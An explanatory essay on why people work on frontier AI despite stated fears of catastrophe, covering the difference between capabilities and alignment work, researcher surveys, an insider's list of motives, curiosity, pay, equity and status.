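# Why people build frontier AI: curiosity, status, power, and the argument that alignment is a capabilities problem

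## Who builds frontier AI, and how their motives can be known

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its Google DeepMind division; and Meta. Thousands of people at these companies work to make the systems more capable. Many of them expect the work to lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and then to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. Some, including chief executives and chief scientists, also say publicly that the result could be a catastrophe. Why they build it anyway is partly a question of what motivates people and partly of whether any of their reasons is good enough.

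### Capabilities work and alignment work

Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems do more, or do the same things better or more cheaply. A central example is pretraining, the stage in which a company trains a very large neural network to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, described the daily work in a comment on an employees' petition. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the comment along with the list of signatories. Joseph wrote that the team builds computing infrastructure, optimises code, and designs and analyses experiments, and that the company's own models do more of this work every month.

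Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching it and when it is more capable than they are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines it as ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests, which is harder, since what a developer intends may not be in everyone's interest. A typical alignment project looks for ways people can check work they could not have done themselves, for instance by having one model point out the flaws in another model's answer before a person judges it. Good behaviour in a test proves little about later behaviour. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google, wrote in a comment on the same petition that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Alignment research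 is one part of safety work, which covers anything meant to lower the chance that AI causes serious harm, such as protection against misuse by criminals.

Some work advances both alignment and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developers train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. This makes the model more useful and brings it closer to doing what people want. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the state of the field, says RLHF works pretty well for current models but expects it to fall short for superhuman ones, because it relies on human judgement and humans will not be able to judge reliably what such models do. Another essay, *Alignment and capabilities*, adds that some failures may be inherent in the method, so that more of the same training on a stronger model would not remove them.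 *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide aimed partly at capabilities researchers, treats overlap between the two as common and lists projects that advance both.

Job titles reveal little about who does which. Joseph signed the petition as "Member of Technical Staff", and so did Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes about restraining AI development.

### The puzzle, and the people for whom it does not arise

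In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, publicly resigned. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful.

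Two current Anthropic employees then confirmed some of this. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

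Hubinger and Marks do safety work, which readily explains why they are there. The choice is harder to explain for people who do capabilities work. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 of feeling "quite afraid" of every path that does not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. He was commenting on "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that Joseph and Dotiwalla also signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. On 28 July, the day it appeared, it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among them. The signatories were not asking anyone to stop, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes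 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a policy group, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

A person can build something they fear without contradicting themselves. They may think that the danger will be the same whoever builds it, that it will be smaller if the right people do, or that the possible gains are worth the risk. They may also enjoy the work and avoid dwelling on where it leads.

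Many AI researchers, though, have nothing to reconcile, because extinction is not what worries them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this. The team, at University College London, collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related fields between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, so the answers were well over a year old when the results came out. The stated response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. The final analysis used 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited.

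The researchers asked one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, giving an answer up to three labels if it touched on several things. Existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, came to 3.4%. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

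The low figure is real, but it is easy to read too much into it. Worries about "alignment and control" were counted separately, at 4.0%, and some of those respondents surely had the same kind of disaster in mind. Counting both categories gives at most 7.4%. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. A person's chief worry also doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone may put the chance at 5% and still worry more about disinformation. The respondents' views on the balance of risks and benefits are more relevant to the puzzle. Some 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or match its risks, and a researcher with that opinion needs no special explanation for working on AI. Only 9% thought the risks greater.

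Field's survey is weaker evidence to the contrary than it first seems. Of 111 respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but agreeing with that statement commits a respondent to very little, and 43% also agreed that people generally overstate such risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample held both opinions. In addition, 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. The sample also included researchers from a safety fellowship, who made up most of its safety specialists.

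Neither survey specifically sampled the staff of frontier companies. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in government and many kinds of industry. Two-thirds of Field's respondents were academics, and 16%, fewer than twenty people, came from industry. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry, but "industry" includes firms that only use AI, for example to sort parcels.

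AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for employees in AI, has been running a survey with Coventry University for staff at frontier AI companies, namely Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It was still recruiting in June 2026, and no results appear to be public. The questions cover whether employees have worries they could raise, what stops them and where they would take them. Even the full results would therefore provide little evidence about why people took the job.

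### An insider's list

In the absence of such data, the most useful inventory of reasons is an informal one. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, posted it online in the mid-2020s, as a wry description of people he knew. Among those who work on capabilities, Gao distinguished people who

- think international coordination hopeless, and want to build superintelligence before someone worse does;
- think coordination possible, and want to build superintelligence before governments ban it;
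- fear that the boom will collapse into a long "AI winter" unless superintelligence arrives soon;
- regard superintelligence as inevitable and like being part of the course of history;
- have an idea they have always dreamed of trying;
- like being able to say that they contributed to something millions of people use;
- find the technical problems interesting and fun;
- believe that alignment is itself a capabilities problem;
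- expect a big breakthrough to bring glory.

This is Gao's impression of his acquaintances. He gave no numbers, the types overlap, and the wording is his rather than theirs. Still, he has observed these people more closely than any survey team has. He also described two kinds of safety researcher, whose opposing views on international coordination match those of the first two kinds of capabilities researcher. Those who think coordination is hopeless want to solve the technical problem in time, while those who think it is possible work on policy. If people with the same belief about coordination can choose either capabilities or safety work, something other than that belief must also influence their choice.

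Nobody on the list works for the salary, wants power, or simply hopes that AI will cure diseases. These omissions may reflect what colleagues say to each other more than what motivates them, since few people tell a friend at work that they came for the money.

One reader replied that most of the entries can be reduced to status and power. Status is the respect and deference that others choose to give a person, while power is the ability to decide what happens, even against others' wishes. A researcher who invents a widely admired training method gains status but may have no say in whether the company releases the model trained with it. A board member whom nobody in the field admires can have a vote on the decision.

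### Reasons, motives, incentives and justifications

A stated reason is what people say when asked why they do something. A motive is what actually leads them to do it, so without it they would act differently. An incentive is an external reward or penalty for an act, whether or not it influences them. A justification is a consideration that would make the act right, whether or not anyone acts on it.

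An engineer might say that she joined a frontier AI company because a careful developer is better than a careless one. That is her stated reason. Her shares in the company are an incentive, and whether they are also a motive depends on whether she would leave if they became worthless. Whether careful developers really make the outcome safer is a question about justification, and the answer doesn't depend on why she joined or whether she believes the argument. Much of the public dispute over AI companies confuses these things, as if exposing a selfish motive refuted an argument or sincerity supported one.

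People also have more than one motive at a time. If either the money or the mission would be enough to keep the engineer in the job, then the engineer will stay when only one is taken away, and someone who tests each motive this way would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Four kinds of evidence

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of motives and the easiest to shape. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the language of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so signing it was not an act of defiance, even though it reads like a revolt by employees.

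What employees say publicly may depend as much on what their employer tolerates as on what they believe. When the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on extinction risk in 2023, TIME noted that nobody from Meta had signed it. Three years later, 62 Meta employees signed the petition. Their beliefs may have changed, or the company's attitude, or the people it employs. Those with the most to say may also avoid saying it under their own names. AIWI has documented 6 named cases of insiders raising concerns and 16 anonymous ones. Statements deserve more weight when they embarrass the speaker's employer, as Hubinger's did while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

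Surveys can reach people who would never post a statement, and can offer them anonymity. But response rates are low, and both surveys of researchers covered risks and opinions, not why people do their work. Even a survey about motives would collect only the reasons people give, which would probably be the most presentable ones, and people may not know their own motives very well.

Private documents, such as diaries, emails and internal memos, record what people say without a public audience. The richest example is the private papers of OpenAI's founders, which became public through a lawsuit. Such documents exist for only a handful of leaders, so we can learn almost nothing from them about the thousands of engineers below. The parties to a dispute also pick out the passages that help their case. And people who email a co-founder usually want something from the reader, so they may not be candid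 about their motives.

The most direct evidence of a motive is what people do when a reward changes. If pay rises, nothing else changes, and more people join, then pay attracted them. Coxon's case shows why conduct can be better evidence than words. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July while still at Anthropic, apparently giving up little, and left in September, when the company was reportedly weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. Even so, outsiders cannot tell how much money he gave up, because that depends on which shares he already owned. One resignation is also weak evidence about the motives of the people who stayed. Rewards also seldom change one at a time. A researcher who moves from a university to a frontier company gets a higher salary, far more computing power, new colleagues and a more famous employer at once, so the move alone cannot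 show which of them mattered.

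## Curiosity and the pleasure of the work

Two entries on Gao's list, the long-cherished idea and the fun of the technical problems, are about the work itself, and neither requires an opinion about superintelligence.

### What the work is like

One typical task is writing a kernel, a short program that runs directly on an AI chip and performs one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The programmer usually has a slow version that gives the right answer and wants a fast one that gives the same answer. A first attempt may leave the chip idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. The programmer rearranges the steps so that the chip reuses data it already holds, checks that the answers still match, and times the new version. It can take only a few minutes to find out whether the idea worked. This small puzzle is also capabilities work, because a company that runs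 the same kernel on thousands of chips for months can save a lot of money, or train a larger model for the same money, if the kernel becomes a few per cent faster.

Another task is improving a training metric. In pretraining the usual metric is the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text. A researcher changes one thing, such as how much the network adjusts after each batch of examples, trains a small network for an hour or so, and compares its loss with the previous version's. Researchers keep the changes that lower the loss and discard the rest, which they call hill climbing. Full-size training runs take weeks or months, so most of the quick feedback comes from small ones, and part of the skill is guessing which gains will hold up at full size. The results are also easy to see, because a network that produced gibberish early in training later writes paragraphs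 that make sense.

Much of the difficulty is working out what went wrong. *leogao's shortform*, a page of informal posts and replies, includes a list of mistakes such as training with the wrong loss function, choosing a learning rate that is too high or low, loading the wrong saved copy of the model, or accidentally wiping a network's memory at each step. Many such mistakes don't crash the program but produce a disappointing number. The researcher then has to work out whether the idea or the code was bad, which can be maddening, although there is an answer to find.

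People also compete over scores. *What's the deal with evals*, an informal essay on evaluations, the tests that measure what models can do, describes a "primal urge to see number go up". Every new test gives companies another score to improve, so even a test meant for safety can encourage capabilities work. The essay offers no data on how often this happens.

Gao named kernels and hill climbing as work that is "viscerally fun" apart from any status it brings, and he offered his own past as evidence. Long before AI was a big deal, he did machine learning for fun, without being paid, seeking glorious results, or publishing the work. This is better evidence than most statements about motives, because it concerns what he did when the usual rewards were missing. It is still one person's recollection, and a hobby requires little sacrifice. Someone who enjoys the work as a hobby may not enjoy it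 enough to stay in a job they think is dangerous.

### "Technically sweet"

The best-known statement of this motive comes from nuclear physics. In April 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists built the first atomic bombs, testified before a government board that was deciding whether he was a security risk. One allegation was that he had kept people from working on the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against developing it, partly on moral grounds. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints the testimony.

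On 13 April, questioned by his own lawyer, Oppenheimer said that the committee's report would have had a different tone if its members had known in 1949 what they learned by early 1951, when the physicist Edward Teller was finding a workable approach. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He thought the same had happened with the atomic bomb, which nobody had opposed making. He said that the moral and political issues were "never again mentioned" in the committee's later reports on the hydrogen bomb.

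In context, Oppenheimer's remark mainly explains why a moral objection to the hydrogen bomb faded, though people often quote it as a confession about building the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. He had been accused of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, so he had some reason to attribute his change of mind to physics. He also said that day that, with the later technical knowledge, the committee would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. A workable design made the problem more attractive to American physicists, and it also meant that Soviet physicists could probably solve it. Oppenheimer's testimony does not separate these two effects.

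Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, testified six days later that he was "unhappy to admit" he had not paid much attention to the moral problems during the war. He said that they had a very hard job to do and that contributing to victory seemed most important. He and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan, or a little before. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos before the bomb was ready, later said that scientific curiosity was the reason he had heard most often from those who stayed.

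But Bethe's later conduct suggests that technical sweetness is not always enough to draw a physicist into a project. In October 1949 Teller tried to recruit him to work on the hydrogen bomb, and Teller's ideas impressed him. After long discussions with his wife and two physicist friends, Bethe concluded that even a victorious war with such weapons would destroy what they were fighting for, and he refused. He joined the following summer, after the Korean War broke out, mainly hoping to prove that the weapon was impossible.

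Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the development of modern neural networks, adopted Oppenheimer's phrase. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation at the Royal Society in London in which Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He did not expect human-level AI before 2070, so the worst consequences seemed more than half a century away.

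In May 2023, after Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, the New York Times reported that he used to answer questions like Bostrom's by paraphrasing Oppenheimer but no longer did. He instead gave "the normal excuse" in that interview, that somebody else would have done the work if he had not (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Eight years earlier he had contrasted the usual arguments with the truth, so the newer answer may reflect how he had come to feel about his work more than why he had done it.

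Hinton has since said that curiosity is what ordinarily motivates AI researchers. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that short-term profits drive the research for the companies' owners, while researchers work on problems they are curious about. He says researchers have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos, and do not begin by asking about the future of humanity.

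The two motives fit together well because owners decide which problems get chips and salaries, and a researcher only has to find one of those problems interesting. But Hinton's description suits a university laboratory of the 2000s better than a company that has announced it is building superintelligence. Clyde, Hubinger and Marks have clearly asked about the future of humanity, as had many of the others who signed the petition.

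### Curiosity and judgement

Curiosity mostly affects what people pay attention to, and it can do this without convincing them that a technology is safe. An engineer whose kernel runs at half its possible speed has a definite question, a way to answer it before lunch, and colleagues who want to hear the result. The question of where the work as a whole is leading has none of these advantages. No experiment will settle it by the end of the week, and the answer hardly depends on this one kernel. On any given day it is reasonable to put the question off, and someone can do so for years without ever deciding to ignore it.

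Scientists who wait until after a technical success to argue about what to do have by then lost some of their choices. In early 1950 Bethe wanted the United States to try once more for an agreement with the Soviet Union, partly because countries might find it easier to renounce a weapon that did not yet exist than one that did.

People who enjoy a line of work also tend to find reasons for it. Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 AI researchers for a wider study, spoke to David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, in February 2022. Duvenaud thought many academics had "pretty flimsy stories" about why they worked in their niche (Gates, 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*). He said that having a principled reason to use a method is an easy way to fool yourself into working on something, and that he might still be doing it himself.

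None of this explains people like Clyde, who has thought about where the work is leading and is afraid of it. Enjoying the work can at most make the arguments for staying easier for such people to accept, since it hasn't kept them from thinking about the consequences.

### What researchers report

Duvenaud's path into the field began when he found the website of Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who argues that beauty, humour and creativity can have technical definitions. Then he read E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, which made it sound as if one simple method could handle all reasoning under uncertainty. He found deep learning, the training of large neural networks, intellectually unsatisfying, but took it up "reluctantly" because it worked so well.

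The pleasure of the work led him away from the frontier. By 2022 he had settled in what he called a "really fun niche", where he could make satisfying technical developments without engineering on the scale of DeepMind or OpenAI. He liked thinking about an idea with a few people, getting a proof of concept to work and letting others build on it. He said that if he were trying his hardest to make AGI, he would be working on something else, with hundreds of colleagues and massive experiments.

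When Gates asked Duvenaud what motivated him, Duvenaud first said that our motivations are not very clear to us and that "status or something" was probably number one. He added that it really bothers him not to understand things, and that the people he gets to spend time with are another huge motivation. A reader who knew only the story of how he entered the field would think curiosity was his sole motive.

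Numbers on this subject are scarce. *Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) reports a small survey of researchers who work on AI for games. Michael Cook, a game-AI researcher, emailed 114 authors of papers from two 2021 conferences. Six emails failed to arrive, and he recorded 27 responses. He began with an open question about why they had written a recent paper, to avoid suggesting answers. About half mentioned personal interest in the topic, and some were studying games they had played for decades. He then asked them to rate particular motives from 1 to 5. Personal interest had the highest average, at 4.7, and commercialisation the lowest, at 1.93, or 1.5 among those under 30.

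Cook tells readers to treat these figures as anecdotal, and the small sample is not the only reason for caution. He invited the authors to pass the survey on to their co-authors, so the exact number of people who could have answered is unknown. People interested in the question of motives may have been more likely to reply. Someone indifferent to commercialising research may still care a lot about earning a good salary. Cook also suspects that respondents played down money, because Lam, whose research on scientists' motives he draws on, found that many scientists did not want to talk about it. People who had left academic research for well-paid company jobs would also be less likely to write papers for these conferences. The survey supports the modest conclusion that curiosity matters a great deal to some people doing AI research that few fear and that seldom makes anyone rich.

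Cook also went through the AI papers from one of the conferences and found that none mentioned the authors' personal interest, even in passing. They justified the work by its usefulness, often by claiming that it would save game developers time or money. Cook admits that he did the same. He wrote his first paper because he wondered whether a computer could design games, but he claimed in it, without evidence, that such systems would ease the burden on developers. When AI researchers give high-minded reasons in public, they may be hiding their enjoyment of the work just as easily as the greed or ambition that people usually suspect.

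### Why not mathematics?

The reader who told Gao that most of his list reduces to status and power also addressed fun, arguing that people who cared only about challenging technical problems would just do mathematics. Pure mathematics has plenty of hard problems and much less money, so choosing AI seems to show an interest in the rewards.

One reply, which seems right, was that capabilities research and mathematics appeal to different people because they offer different kinds of problem. Somebody who loves making a machine run faster may have no patience with proofs. But mathematics gives feedback too. *Eli's shortform feed* contains the argument that mathematics has good feedback loops, and that even alignment proposals get useful feedback when people try to break them. A failed proof also teaches the mathematician something, but somebody has to find the flaw by thinking, whereas a training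 run returns a number even if nobody understands why.

Gao's critic then narrowed the claim, arguing that the interest of AI lies in getting computers to think and achieving exciting results. Without that payoff, the critic said, machine learning would be no more interesting than other fields with a similar mix of experiment and theory. Another participant answered that wanting real results is different from wanting the status and power that often come with them, and that even in pure theory, a problem is more interesting if it leads towards a major conjecture. The critic agreed and thought this supported the original point, since it implies that what people find interesting depends partly on payoff and social context.

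The disagreement is partly about what counts as a reward. A programmer may enjoy seeing the program work, believe that machine intelligence is an important subject, and like being admired for contributing to it, but only the admiration is a form of status. Gao's unpublished hobby projects could give him a working program and an important subject but hardly any admiration, so he, at least, really did enjoy the work.

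The critic's point is stronger when applied to a whole field. Cook counted the papers on procedural generation (the use of software to create parts of a game, such as its levels) at one conference series. None used machine learning in 2012, 2 out of 8 did in 2016, and 12 out of 18 did in 2021. Researchers' basic tastes can't have changed that quickly. The techniques had become more exciting to use, and Cook thinks that funding, career pressure and fashion also played a part. Researchers who switched to machine learning may have been sincerely fascinated by it, but they became fascinated at about the same time as the rewards appeared.

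The mathematics objection therefore shows that enjoying hard problems cannot by itself explain why people choose to work at a frontier AI company, but it does not show that they are pretending to enjoy the work. An engineer who wanted only to write fast kernels could write them for weather simulations and enjoy much the same puzzles.

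## Money, status and glory

An engineer who wrote those kernels for a weather service would also earn much less. Frontier AI companies pay so well that money probably plays some part, though Gao's list includes nobody who works for the salary.

### What the work pays

The most dependable figures on pay come from visa applications, in which US employers must disclose the base salaries of foreign staff. Inc. Russia reports that researchers in about a year of OpenAI's filings had salaries of $245,000 to $685,000. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* (2025) reports that 14 technical employees at Anthropic had salaries of $300,000 to $690,000.

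Shares add far more. A Wall Street Journal analysis, republished by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, put OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 at an average of $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. After adjusting for inflation, that was about 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public. The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary suggest even higher pay. Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts salary and shares there at about $3.1 million per person in 2025, roughly double the year before. The 110 employees included sales and marketing staff, so the researchers probably received more than that average. But about two-thirds of the total was shares, which Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* notes are an accounting cost,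 not money paid out. OpenAI is not publicly traded, so in practice its staff can sell shares only in occasional sales to investors.

Anthropic's staff have been able to sell their shares more easily since the company went public in November 2026. Its filing for the listing showed personnel costs of $1.711 billion in one quarter, mostly in stock. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that this comes to more than $100,000 per employee per month. At the offer price, employees held shares and options worth about $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Estimates differ on how evenly they share this wealth. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 96% of the staff hold more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra, which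 counted only vested shares and assumed a lower valuation, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least that much.

Anthropic employees who received stock options up to 2023 can buy shares at an average of 52 cents, compared with an offer price of $83. Nobody promised them $44 million when they joined, and they were betting on a small company that might have failed. Their present wealth is therefore weak evidence of why they joined, though it gives them a reason to stay, at least while some of their shares have yet to vest. But Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four in five joined when a fortune was much easier to foresee.

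### Offers and refusals

In mid-2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began recruiting for a new superintelligence team. Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called such statements false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, and the company's chief technology officer said only a few leadership roles paid a premium. The Decoder (2025) reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, including at least ten to OpenAI employees. These sums were exceptional even at Meta, where the median research scientist earned around $400,000 a year, according to Fortune (2025).

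At the end of June, *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort* (Sternlicht, 2025) noted that Altman was at least partly wrong to say that Meta had failed to win over his staff. Meta eventually hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, and in August OpenAI gave some of its researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, in some cases worth millions. OpenAI's managers evidently believed that money affects who stays.

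The best-known refusals came from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. WIRED reported that Meta had offered several of the startup's staff between $200 million and more than $1 billion over several years, and that all of them declined. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) attributes the refusals to their sense of mission. Meta disputed parts of the story and said it had made offers to only a handful of people.

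A person who turns down $200 million must value the alternative at least as much, but the alternative may also include a lot of money. Thinking Machines, for example, was worth $12 billion on paper. If one of its employees hypothetically owned 1% of it, that stake would be worth $120 million. Refusing the offer would then imply that the mission, colleagues, independence and hopes of a higher valuation were together worth at least $80 million to them. A second hundred million dollars also changes a person's life much less than the first, so people who are already rich can more easily follow their other preferences.

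Several refusals and loyalties did not last. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, declined a Meta package that the Wall Street Journal valued at up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". He joined Meta months later on undisclosed terms, and TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* recounts press reports from September 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that a group of key Thinking Machines employees returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Five of the startup's founding members went to Meta that spring.

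One OpenAI employee told WIRED that the reported sum was "about how much it would take for me to go work at Meta". Others doubted that they would have as much influence there. The first employee would have moved for enough money, but the sum was high because moving meant giving up something else of value. All of them would have gone on doing capabilities work whichever offer they chose, so their refusals show how they compared employers but little about why they were in the field.

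### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the commitment at $112 billion at the offer price. Gerut (2026) notes in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that the pledges are not legally binding. Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a similar promise, in 2024, and critics say it has little oversight.

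If the founders keep their pledge, each will still have about $4 billion, more than the $3.7 billion Forbes estimated each was worth in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported the pledge. The pledge is good evidence that they do not want to spend $20 billion each on themselves, though hardly anyone could spend that much. It is weaker evidence about whether they would have built the company for an ordinary salary. They can also give the money away without giving up influence, because their awards allow them to keep control of Anthropic after donating the shares, and a donor of that size has a lot of say over which causes flourish.

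People can also want money for unselfish reasons. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, Anthropic staff who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for every one pledged. An employee who gives up $1 million in shares can therefore direct $4 million to a charity, and someone might take a job at Anthropic for this reason. Few people have written about wanting money for themselves as plainly as Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who asked in his diary what would take him to $1 billion.

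### How status works in research

*The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, distinguishes two ways of gaining status. Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, and people submit because they fear being harmed if they resist. Prestige is deference that people give freely to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. Henrich and Gil-White argued that prestige arose because people learn by imitation. Learners do better if they can watch the most skilled person closely, so they offer respect and small favours in return for access. The theory predicts that people will avoid a dominant person but seek out a prestigious one.

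Status here means prestige rather than power, and prestige may explain why talented researchers cluster. Newcomers want to work near the best researchers to learn from them, and the best researchers enjoy the newcomers' respect, so a company that has hired a few stars will find it easier to hire more.

Almost everyone seems to want some of this respect. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015), the psychologists Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed research from several fields to see whether people want status for itself or only as a means to other things, such as belonging to a group. They found that people's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much others respect them, that people react strongly when they are about to lose that respect, and that they tend to choose settings where they rank higher. The pattern held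 across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, and they concluded that the desire for status is fundamental.

That conclusion makes it likely that status matters to AI researchers, but a motive that everyone has cannot explain why some people build frontier AI and others become surgeons. To explain that, we need to know whose respect each person wants. Some effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, have argued that capabilities researchers should lose status among them. Others answered that leading machine-learning researchers get their respect elsewhere, so shunning them would only push them away. Both sides assumed that status influences career choices, but they disagreed about whose respect matters to these researchers.

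Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. The sociologist Robert Merton described the consequences in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). Newton, as president of the Royal Society, secretly helped write the report that judged his own dispute with Leibniz over who had invented calculus. Merton noticed that even modest scientists fought over priority, and that colleagues with nothing to gain fought on their behalf. He attributed these fights more to the values of science, which prizes originality above all, than to anyone's vanity.

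Merton later argued that several people often make the same discovery independently. If so, whoever comes first gets the credit for something the world would soon have had anyway. A researcher who beats a rival by six months may be famous for life, while everyone else just gets the result six months sooner. If the result is dangerous, they may be better off getting it later. So rewards for being first can make people hurry even when hurrying does no good.

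### Paying to do science

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) measured how much pay scientists give up for the chance to do science. He collected data on biologists finishing postdoctoral posts who had received several job offers, and compared the offers made to the same person to hold ability constant. The ablest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so a simple comparison of salaries can hide the pay they give up for that freedom. Offers with more opportunity to do science came with lower pay. In the working-paper version, firms that let their employees publish paid on average 25% less. The pattern remained when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

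The finding does not separate curiosity from status, since scientists earn credit by publishing. Part of the 25% could be an investment rather than a sacrifice, because publications can help a scientist get a better job later. The subjects were also biologists in the 1990s, choosing among employers very different from OpenAI.

Stern's result makes AI salaries harder to interpret. Frontier companies keep many of their methods secret, and a researcher who can't publish loses much of the public credit that Merton described. If AI researchers resemble Stern's biologists, some of their pay compensates them for that loss. But frontier companies also let researchers run experiments on thousands of chips, which no university can match, and this should allow the companies to pay less. Nobody appears to have compared rival job offers to AI researchers, as Stern did for biologists, so we do not know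 which effect is larger.

### Respect inside AI companies

There is little systematic evidence about what earns respect inside frontier companies, but how researchers present themselves gives some hints. Tulloch's website names the OpenAI models he helped to train, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. Semafor reported that he waited to leave Meta until it had launched Muse, its AI agent. The press likewise introduces Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta hired from OpenAI, as a co-creator of ChatGPT. A credit on a famous model seems to give a researcher some of the status that a famous paper gives an academic, and outsiders can recognise the model without knowing what the researcher contributed.

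Researchers have also become minor celebrities. During the 2025 hiring contest, the technology podcast TBPN announced their moves between companies with graphics that looked like baseball cards, marked "TRADED" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Pay can also be a mark of rank, so someone who has no use for the money may still care that a rival received more. A $100 million bonus is nearly six times the median pay of chief executives at large US companies in 2024.

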